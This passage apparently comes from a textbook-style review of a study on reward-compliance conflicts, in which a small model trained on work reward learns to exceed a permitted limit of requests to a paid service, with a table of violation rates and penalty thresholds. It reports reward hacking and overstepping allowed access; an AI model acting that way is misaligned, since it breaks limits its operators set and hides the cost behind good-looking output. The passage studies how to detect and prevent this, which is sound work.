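Training a model on a specification can teach it to break the rules even if the specification has no contradictions. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies tasks that a model can complete while following every rule, but where it can earn more reward by breaking one. For instance, an agent may be allowed to make at most ten requests to a paid service. Ten are enough to finish the job, but the reward depends on the amount of work done, and the agent could do more with 15.

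Shen defines such a conflict by two conditions. Let C be the set of ways to do the task that follow the rules, and let V be the reward, measured from a baseline of zero:

- Some way of doing the task in C meets the basic goal and has V ≥ 0.
- The highest V in C is lower than the highest V outside it.

The first condition means that the requirements don't contradict each other, so a solver that checks only whether they are compatible would find no problem. The conflict is a trade-off between reward and compliance, and maximising the reward leads to the violation.

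A designer can check both conditions before training. One example of work that follows the rules proves the first. To prove the second, the designer needs an upper limit on the reward available within the rules and one violation that earns more. For example, if an agent can earn at most 0.70 by following the rules but earns 0.95 by breaking them with extra requests, that violation shows the conflict.

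With the same numbers, a penalty of λ for every violation makes following the rules the best choice when λ is greater than 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. This threshold is another switching weight, with the same limits as the one for flattering answers in the previous section.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on such tasks. The instructions always stated the rules. One version of the reward counted only the work, and the other also subtracted 1 for any violation. The results below come from 48 attempts at a task with limited permission to use an outside service:

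| | Before training | Work reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts in which a violation earned more than any permitted method could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Task completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average amount of work done (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

The work was real, so someone who looked only at output would conclude that training on the work reward had gone very well. With the penalty, the model did much less work, because most of the extra work had come from breaking the rule. When Shen allowed it to make more requests, it made them, and its output rose to 0.965.

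Reducing the share of faulty tasks delayed profitable violations but didn't prevent them. At the same early stage of training, they occurred in 81.3% of attempts when every training task contained the conflict, and in 18.8% when a quarter did. After 128 updates, the model trained on the smaller share reached 97.9%. A designer who runs a short pilot with a few faulty tasks could therefore see a low violation rate and wrongly conclude that the faulty tasks do little harm.

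Adding the penalty after the model had learned to break the rules removed only some of the violations, which is a good reason to look for these conflicts before training. Shen's check is easiest to apply in environments like the study's, where a program has the rules built in and records every action. It would be much harder to apply to a rule such as "do not flatter the user", because somebody would first have to decide which answers break it.
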